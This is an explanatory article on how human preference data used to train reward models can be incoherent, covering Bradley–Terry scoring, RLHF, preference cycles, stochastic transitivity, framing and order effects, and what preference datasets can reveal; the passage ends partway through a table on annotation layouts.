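# Incoherent Preferences in Value Learning and How They Can Be Exploited

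## Preference models and three ways they can be incoherent

Value learning is the design of AI systems that infer what people want and act on the inference. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons in which a person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a preference model, which predicts, usually as a probability, which of two options a person would choose. They then train another system to produce the options that people would probably choose according to the model, so any errors in the preference model are also errors in the training target.

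Standard preference models assume that all answers come from one stable set of values. Real answers often don't fit this assumption. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A (a cycle), or may reverse a choice when someone rewords the question. Preferences like these are incoherent. Long before language models, psychologists, economists and voting theorists worked out how to define such failures exactly, and how to tell them apart from careless answers and from disagreement between people.

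### From comparisons to a training target

The usual preference model is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score $s$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model is easier to work with in its equivalent log-odds form. The odds of choosing A over B are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In this model, the log-odds equal $s_A - s_B$.

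Suppose A has a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. The log-odds of A over B are 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the same is true of B over C. The log-odds of A over C are 2, a probability of 0.88. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to shape a model's behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, fine-tune it on good answers from experts, and then collect comparisons between responses. In the tutorial's example, someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Raters prefer a response that drafts a polite apology with a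 new deadline over one that recommends saying you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it.

Next the developers fit a reward model, which is a preference model that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. They look for the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

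where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model that puts the winner one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. One that puts the loser a point ahead incurs 1.31.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi$ is the model's policy (its probabilities of giving each response) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy it started with, the quantity to maximize is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy then has a simple form:

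$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy favour high-scoring responses more strongly. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring the better one. The higher-scoring response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. With no penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the optimal policy gives the top-scoring response every time. So a moderate preference among raters can turn into near-certain behaviour, and small errors in the scores can matter as much as large ones. Developers can then gather comparisons of the new responses and repeat the process.

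Direct preference optimization, a popular method, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumption about where the comparisons come from.

### Three kinds of incoherence

**Across options.** Answers about different pairs can conflict with each other. If scores exist, the log-odds round any triangle of options must sum to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

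$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$$

Conversely, if every triangle sums to zero, giving C a score of 0 and every other option its log-odds against C reproduces all the probabilities. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that the error no choice of scores can remove has a lower bound that grows with the square of the sum. The psychologist Duncan Luce proved an older version of the condition in 1959, which He and Natenzon (2023) restate in *Moderate Utility*: if someone answers the three questions independently, a cycle in one direction must be exactly as likely as a cycle in the other.

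Preferences across options can be incoherent without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B and 60% choose B over C. The Bradley–Terry model then requires 69% to choose A over C. If the true figure is 65%, the ranking A, B, C is still sensible, but no Bradley–Terry scores match all three percentages.

**Across descriptions.** The probability of choosing A over B should not depend on which of several equivalent wordings the chooser reads, or on which option comes first. It's called a framing effect when the wording changes the probability, and an order effect when the order does.

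*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 language models on choices between gambles, with the chance of winning written either as a fraction, such as 7/24, or as a percentage, such as 29.16%. The models' choices passed a basic consistency test (weak stochastic transitivity, defined below) in 70% of cases with fractions and 78% with percentages. The gap is modest, but there would have been none if the models had treated the two notations alike.

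Averaging results across both option orders, a common way to correct for position, can accidentally hide order effects. A system that always picks the first option will choose A 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, so on average it looks indifferent between A and B. The averages may be perfectly coherent even though the content of the options didn't affect either set of answers.

Deciding when two descriptions are equivalent takes some judgement. A fraction and the matching percentage clearly are. But if a doctor mentions the survival rate rather than the death rate, the patient might reasonably take that choice as a hint, and then the two descriptions carry different information.

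**Over time.** A value learner has beliefs about what a person wants and revises them with new evidence. These beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and the learner updates by conditionalization, which means that when it learns something, it adopts the probabilities it already had conditional on that thing. Coherent beliefs have the martingale property, which means that the learner's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by their probability.

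For example, a system gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that a user cares more about privacy than convenience. It is about to ask the user a yes-or-no question. A privacy-minded user would say yes with probability 0.8, and any other user would say yes with probability 0.3.

- The chance of a yes is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A yes would raise the belief to 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.
- The chance of a no is 0.4. A no would lower the belief to 0.12/0.4 = 0.3.
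- The average future belief is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is where the system started.

A system might assign a probability of 0.6 now but expect to assign 0.7, on average, after the question. It can then predict which way it will change its mind. If it has a good reason for the prediction, it should already have raised its probability. Otherwise, something other than evidence will cause the change. An uninfluenceable learner, whose actions cannot alter the facts that determine its goal, is never in this position, which is why uninfluenceability matters for safety.

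Researchers also test whether language models have this property. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's confidence before and after it reasons about a question, and treats statistical violations of the property as a sign of belief entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test by regressing each change in belief on the belief that preceded it. Rational updating implies a slope of zero. A positive slope means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned towards, and a negative slope means it overreacts. A single large change in belief isn't evidence of a violation, because the property concerns averages. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a stricter setting, in which a language model's only new information is its own earlier answers. Its beliefs should then show no systematic drift, and if they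 have the martingale property, they converge.

The martingale property is closely related to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that if you are certain you will later have some degree of belief, you should have it now. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, treats this as a special case of the martingale property for agents who update on evidence, and adds to the general version the condition that you are certain you will remain rational. The condition is needed because someone who knows that wine will make them overconfident about driving tonight should not become confident at noon. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* discusses why apparent counterexamples to the principle also look like a problem for conditionalization, since similar betting arguments support both. The wine case shows a limit of the martingale property: a learner that expects someone to tamper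 with its beliefs has good reason not to defer in advance to the beliefs that result.

Coherence over time is also much weaker than accuracy. A belief that never moves, whatever the evidence, has the martingale property.

A model can have one of these three kinds of incoherence without the others. A reward model assigns one number to each response, so for any fixed set of descriptions its predictions are coherent across options, even if its training data contained many cycles. But it can still give different scores to two paraphrases of the same response.

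### Noise, disagreement and the two-thirds cycle

A rater whose answers to the same comparison vary, for example by picking A over B 73% of the time, may still have entirely coherent preferences. Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people offered the same choice repeatedly often don't pick the same option every time, and he concluded that preference needs a probabilistic definition (quoted in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober). The Bradley–Terry model is designed to handle this kind of variation.

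Noise can produce cycles. Three pairwise comparisons among A, B and C have eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so a rater who flips a coin each time will produce a cycle one time in four. One observed cycle is therefore weak evidence of incoherent preferences. The definitions of incoherence apply to the underlying choice probabilities, which researchers have to estimate from repeated choices.

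A coherent person's answers may vary for at least two reasons, which Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) contrast in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*. The person may have one fixed ranking and make mistakes in reporting it, or may report perfectly while the ranking itself changes from one occasion to the next. The choice of theory affects whether someone is judged intransitive. The study they comment on, by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), used a numerical index to class 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. Brown and colleagues reanalysed its data with explicit probability models of both kinds and found strong evidence in only seven participants for a model that allows intransitivity. A transitive model fitted fourteen best, and the data did not settle the matter for the other nine.

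Disagreement is a separate issue again, and it can imitate incoherence perfectly. Consider three raters, each with a consistent ranking:

| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Pooled result** | **A, 2/3** | **B, 2/3** | **C, 2/3** |

Their pooled preferences favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these probabilities, because the log-odds around the cycle would have to sum to zero. Here each is log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three options the same score and predicts 1/2 for every comparison.

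Yet each rater in the table has a coherent ranking. The pooled figures are incoherent because the preference model treats three people as one. The same probabilities could come from a single person who has each of the three rankings a third of the time. Pairwise frequencies can't distinguish these cases, even though the cases call for different responses. With three raters, one might keep their views separate, whereas a single person may just need more time to think.

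Not every cycle can come from a mixture of consistent raters. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since agreeing with all three would make it a cycle. The three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2 for any mixture of rankings. The cycle with probability 2/3 on each side sums to exactly 2, but one with probability 0.8 on each side sums to 2.4, so no population of consistent raters who report their rankings accurately could produce it.

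The same counting gives a minimum level of inconsistency. If each rater answers all three questions, a consistent set of answers adds at most 2 to the total and a cyclic set adds 3. At least 40% of the sets must be cyclic for the average to reach 2.4.

Errors that are equally likely on every comparison can't explain the excess. They pull each probability towards 1/2 and the sum towards 1.5, which makes the bound easier to satisfy. Song and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the temperature of their language models, which makes choices more random. The average number of test conditions consistent with a mixture of rankings rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, and they attribute the rise to probabilities moving towards 1/2, not to better-organized preferences. Errors that cluster on particular pairs, however, can push the sum above 2, so a breach of the bound strictly rules out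 only a mixture of rankings with accurate reporting.

For three options, adding the same bound for the reverse cycle completes the test. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that checking every triangle is enough for up to five options. With more options, other conditions are also needed, and the full list grows to 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight. Since a language model can give an enormous number of responses to one prompt, triangle tests on real preference data can reveal incoherence but cannot rule it out.

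### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity has several versions when preferences are probabilities. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that A beat C with probability at least 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that A beat C with a probability at least as large as the larger of the other two.

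Weak stochastic transitivity guarantees that majority choices form a ranking. It neither implies that the choice probabilities come from a mixture of rankings nor follows from their doing so. The table below applies the conditions to some of the examples above and to two others.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Bradley–Terry | Strong | Weak | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
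| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.33 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | no | no | no | no |

The third row contains real data, which He and Natenzon take from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Edward Russo. Prison inmates in Michigan were asked which of two rectangles was larger. Rectangle A was slightly larger than B and C, which had equal areas. The inmates correctly chose A over B, which had a similar shape, 85% of the time, but chose A over C, which had a different shape, only 67% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, but few people would call them irrational, because rectangles with different shapes are harder to compare.

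Preferences behave the same way. In an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, retold by He and Natenzon, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle clearly better than it was, but doesn't settle the choice against the pony. He and Natenzon show that the score model can cover such cases with a modest change, dividing the difference in scores by a measure of how different the two options are. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the modified model works exactly when the probability that A beats C is higher than the smaller of those two probabilities, or when all three are equal. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review of the experimental evidence that found many violations of the strong condition but little evidence against the weak one.

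So a failure of strong stochastic transitivity is a poor indicator of cycles. It is also a poor test of "random utility", although writers sometimes present it as one because the term has two senses. In the general sense, a random utility model draws a utility for every option from some joint probability distribution each time a person chooses, and the person takes the option with the higher utility. If ties have probability zero, each draw ranks the options, so this model is equivalent to the mixture of rankings. The narrower sense gives each option a fixed score and adds random noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. Dong and colleagues show that it follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws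 has exactly the S-shaped distribution in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from the narrow version. With independent and identically distributed noise, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores and rises with it. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the other two gaps, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as that of choosing A over B or B over C.

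A random utility model doesn't have to satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity, and the three raters in Condorcet's example are one that violates it. Requiring the noise to be independent across options isn't enough to rule out violations. Suppose three fair three-sided dice have faces 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. Each die averages 5 and the rolls are independent, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The noise also has to have the same distribution for every option.

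In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true in the narrow sense of the term, which they use, but not in the general sense. They tested seven open-weight language models on four tasks, including judging jokes and choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and found violations of strong stochastic transitivity too large for any single scale with identical, independent noise. This is good evidence against a single Bradley–Terry score. The violations alone aren't evidence of several rankings inside one model, since people judging rectangles would fail the same test. Chawla and colleagues base their claim of several rankings on a separate finding that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single one did.

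## Cycles in people's choices and in pooled human data

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with some chance of winning a prize and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
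| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded sector of a disc instead of a number. This made small differences in the odds hard to see, while the prizes were easy to compare. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of cyclic choice, and had each of them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight tended to take the bigger prize when the odds were close, but the better odds when the difference was large.

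Tversky attributed such cycles to people ignoring small differences, which then add up. Suppose someone takes the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by at least 3/24, and otherwise takes the one with the bigger prize. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. A and C differ by only 2/24, so this person chooses A for its bigger prize. C and E also differ by 2/24, so they choose C for the same reason. But A and E differ by 4/24, so they choose E for its better chance. The rule produces a cycle without any carelessness or change of mind.

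People who compare chatbot responses could do the same thing. For example, a rater might see three responses, each slightly less accurate but noticeably friendlier than the one before. A rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy would prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, but might still prefer the first to the third. This is a conjecture, since Tversky's participants chose between gambles and, in a second experiment, between fictional college applicants.

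His experiment also can't show how common cycles are, because he selected participants who already looked intransitive. The statistical evidence was weaker than it seemed. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain.

### The reanalysis and the replies

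In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong test, because someone whose ranking changes between occasions can violate it while having transitive preferences on every occasion. They asked instead whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of the data from experiments designed to produce cycles was consistent with such a mixture.

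The result can depend on which test is used. Someone who chooses A over C, C over E and E over A, each 65% of the time, violates weak stochastic transitivity. The same choices pass the mixture test because the three probabilities sum to less than 2, so this person may never have had a cyclic preference.

Michael Birnbaum objected, in a comment in the same journal, that percentages for separate pairs don't show which answers a person gave together. Someone who follows the cycle above in half the sessions and its reverse in the other half chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair. They pass the mixture test even though their preferences are never transitive. Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent and come from a stable distribution. Regenwetter and his co-authors, now joined by Ying Guo, replied that counting whole patterns of answers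 needs similar assumptions. Counting patterns also quickly becomes impractical, since five gambles make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns.

The mixture test can rule out transitive preferences but can't establish them, because a fit to a mixture of rankings shows only that transitive preferences could have produced the choices.

Even so, later work gives little reason to think that most people have cyclic preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the mixture test to people with damage to a brain region involved in valuing options. These participants chose 15 times between the items in each of the ten pairs from a set of five, and their choices were unstable but still transitive. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, drawing on work by Regenwetter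 and his co-authors.

Most of these experiments used much simpler options than a page of text. *Advancing preference testing* notes that cycles may occur when a single test mixes different motivations, and a rater who weighs accuracy, tone and length may well be mixing them. Cycles may therefore be less rare among raters than among people choosing between gambles.

### How often majorities cycle

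Groups can have cyclic preferences even if none of their members do. In Condorcet's example, three consistent raters produce a cycle with a two-thirds majority on every pair. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) count a reward model as capturing a group's preferences if it always gives a higher score, however small the margin, to the response that the majority prefers. They prove that, if there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

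It's enough to look for cycles of three, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways a population might divide among these rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. The rate is similar for a panel of three raters who each pick a ranking at random, where 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

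A cycle somewhere becomes much more likely as the number of responses grows. For a panel of at least three raters and $n$ responses, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A simple argument shows why, for three raters with random rankings. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{n/3}$. That is 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher, because this calculation ignores triples that take responses from different groups.

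A language model can produce far more than 300 responses to a prompt, so under these assumptions a cycle is practically certain. But the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 5.6% however many responses there are. A reward model could still agree with the majority on most comparisons.

### What the theorem assumes about opinions

The theorem assumes that each rater strictly ranks all the responses, independently of the other raters. In the simplest version, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely, so on average raters don't prefer any response to any other.

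The more general version gives each response a weight $\lambda$. A rater picks the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed positive limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than another. For example, if the largest weight is nine times the smallest, raters prefer the best response over the worst one 90% of the time.

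Under this rule, a rater ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log \lambda$ as the score. A reward model could therefore fit the whole population perfectly, and cycles arise only because a panel is a finite sample of it. With three responses whose weights are 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters has a cycle about 2.5% of the time. The chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the panel grows.

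The theorem shows that cycles become nearly certain only as the number of responses grows, although Dong and colleagues describe this as happening when the pool of annotators grows. Even under impartial culture, where extra annotators never reveal a best response, adding annotators only increases the probability of a cycle among three responses from 5.6% to about 8.8%.

The theorem is therefore good evidence that the majority views of a small, fixed panel will contain cycles, but not that the preferences of a large population do. For a large population to have cyclic preferences, opinions have to divide in a particular way, as they do in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data. Other kinds of disagreement rule cycles out. If raters disagree only about length, and each prefers whichever response is closer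 to their own ideal length, Duncan Black's work on voting in the 1940s implies that an odd number of them can't produce a majority cycle, however much their ideals differ.

The position of a cycle in the ranking also matters. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward model that ranked the fourth response first would be right about the majority's favourite, however it ranked the other three. But under the theorem's assumptions, such an overall winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, $n$, grows. For three raters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an overall winner is about a tenth as likely with 100 times as many responses.

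### What human preference datasets show

Finding out how often real raters produce cycles requires measurement, and surprisingly little has been done. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Its transitivity analysis covers only AI judges, whose cycle rates ranged from 4.7% to 15.3%, and gives no figure for people.

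A figure for humans would be meaningless for much of this dataset anyway. Its largest source is SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later yet has a higher vote score. Each comment's score is a single number, so the scores can't form a cycle in which A outscores B, B outscores C and C outscores A. Preferences derived from them are therefore transitive even if the voters' own preferences were not.

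Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to pooled comparisons from three datasets of people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They used increasingly detailed numerical representations of the items. More detail reduced the error from treating different items as the same, but increased the "agreement cost", which is the error from forcing the pooled comparisons onto a single set of scores. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

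These results measure errors of fit and don't include a count of cyclic triples. The agreement cost can be positive without any cycles, because preferences can form a consistent ranking and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Any cycles in the Jester and Sushi data must come from pooling, since one person's ratings or ranking can't be cyclic.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a third dataset out of cycles to test whether their preference model could represent them. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for triples in which, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty, and labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. This gave four sets of 216 to 363 examples.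 These are useful for that test, but they do not show how often cycles occur naturally, because the criterion changes within each cycle.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples that are meant to show cycles under constant criteria. The first has three responses about an arts centre in Mississippi:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
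| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The totals give a consistent ranking of C, A, B. The ratings produce a cycle only if one prefers A to B for honesty, B to C for truthfulness, and C to A for something else, such as instruction following. Zhang and colleagues explain the cycle by saying that some evaluators would prefer B to C and others would prefer C to A. That would be a disagreement between people, and they report no survey of evaluators.

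Switching criteria may still be a common source of cycles in real data. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, considers a rater who judges two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency. Amidei doesn't regard the resulting cycle as a true inconsistency, and warns that transitivity is a less suitable check when the criterion is as vague as "overall quality". Preference data for reward models often come from questions this vague.

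### Why most datasets cannot reveal cycles

In the standard format that Zeng and colleagues describe, each record contains a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and detecting one in an individual's preferences requires the same person to judge all three pairs. Few prompts in preference datasets meet these conditions.

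One reason is cost, since the third comparison looks redundant to anyone who assumes transitivity. Amidei proposes checking raters' consistency on a sample, then letting software skip any pair whose answer follows from earlier ones. If a rater preferred A to B and B to C, the software would record a preference for A over C without asking, so the rest of the data would be transitive even if the rater's preferences were not. Asking raters to rank several responses at once, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models in 2022, also makes cycles impossible.

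When different people judge the three pairs, cycles can appear, but they're hard to interpret. Suppose each pair gets one answer, from a different randomly chosen rater:

| Population | Triples that look cyclic |
|---|---|
| Fits Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 13% |
| Everyone answers at random | 25% |
| Divides equally among Condorcet's three rankings | 33% |

Even a population that fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly produces a cycle in about one triple in eight, so analysts need many answers for each pair to tell whether the underlying majorities are cyclic.

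Cycle rates also depend on what the analyst counts. Amidei calculates that random answers are transitive 75% of the time if raters must pick a winner, but only 48% of the time (13 patterns out of 27) if they can declare a tie. Only two of the 27 patterns are cycles in which every preference is strict. Most of the additional failures aren't cycles. For example, a rater might see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, but still prefer A to C, because two imperceptible differences can add up to a perceptible one.

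Leaving out some triples also changes the baseline. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if B beats both A and C, because the comparison between A and C then can't complete a cycle. If an analyst asks about A and B, then B and C, and keeps only the triples that could still become cyclic, random answers will complete a cycle half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

Individuals can be tested directly for cyclic preferences. *Measurements of Rationality* used 26 choices between options scored on three attributes, arranged so that seven complete triples could be checked for each participant. The same design would work for chatbot responses, but a single pass can't distinguish a cyclic preference from an occasional slip. Tversky's design, which repeats each comparison, would take 200 comparisons per rater for five responses to one prompt. By the end, the raters would probably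 remember many of their earlier answers, so the repetitions would no longer be independent.

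## How wording, order and response format change what raters say

People can also contradict themselves about a single pair of options. Their answer can depend on framing, order, and whether they are asked to score the options or choose between them. Anyone who collects preference data has to pick a wording, order and format, so these effects can get into every dataset.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people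 would die. Under the second, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Nobody answered both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular student was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have accepted the certain outcome under one wording and rejected it under the other.

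The effect has held up well, although later estimates are smaller:

| Data | Chose certain outcome, "saved" | Chose certain outcome, "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis of over 40 studies, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Online workers, Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| Online panel, Prime Panels | 64% | 37% | 27 points |

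The meta-analysis figures come from Kühberger (2023), *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, and the online figures from *Online panels in social science research*. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the size of the effect. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020. They found a somewhat larger effect than an earlier replication with 6,344 people, but Kühberger cites another analysis of the same survey that found an effect of about the usual size.

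An effect like this would matter for a reward model. In the meta-analysis, changing the wording moves the log-odds of choosing the certain outcome from 0.53 to −0.36. This shift of 0.9 points on the Bradley–Terry scale is almost as large as the gap between two responses when 73% of raters prefer the better one. A model trained on an equal mix of the two wordings would learn that people are nearly indifferent, with 52% choosing the certain outcome, which is wrong for both wordings.

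Other kinds of rewording matter less. Kühberger finds weaker evidence that people judge a meat product differently when its label gives the percentage of lean meat instead of fat, and hardly any consistent evidence that stressing gains or losses in a health message matters. In a meta-analysis of studies on food, positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) but almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). If wording generally affects evaluations more than plans, preference data would be subject to the larger effect, because they consist of evaluations.

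Kühberger also disputes the usual conclusion that the disease problem reveals irrationality. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the risky programme covers everyone. In 2001, James Druckman described the certain outcome in full, as 200 people saved and 400 dead, and the framing effect disappeared. Participants may have been responding sensibly to an incomplete description, or taking the speaker's choice of words as a hint. That would make their choices reasonable, but the framing effect would still be a problem for a reward model whose training data record the choice without the alternative wording.

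### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Response format can change which of two options people appear to prefer. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the gambles in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

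Many students chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, and 73% of them did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it in 1979, including when real money was at stake.

A common explanation is that people focus more on the prizes when they price a bet and more on the odds when they choose between bets. Similarly, someone scoring chatbot responses one at a time might attend to different qualities from someone comparing two side by side, so the two formats could favour different responses even when raters are careful.

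### Question order and screen layout

The order of questions can change how people label data for AI systems. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second.

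Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts and collected three sets of labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout:

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
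| All hate speech questions, then all offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All offensive language questions, then all hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

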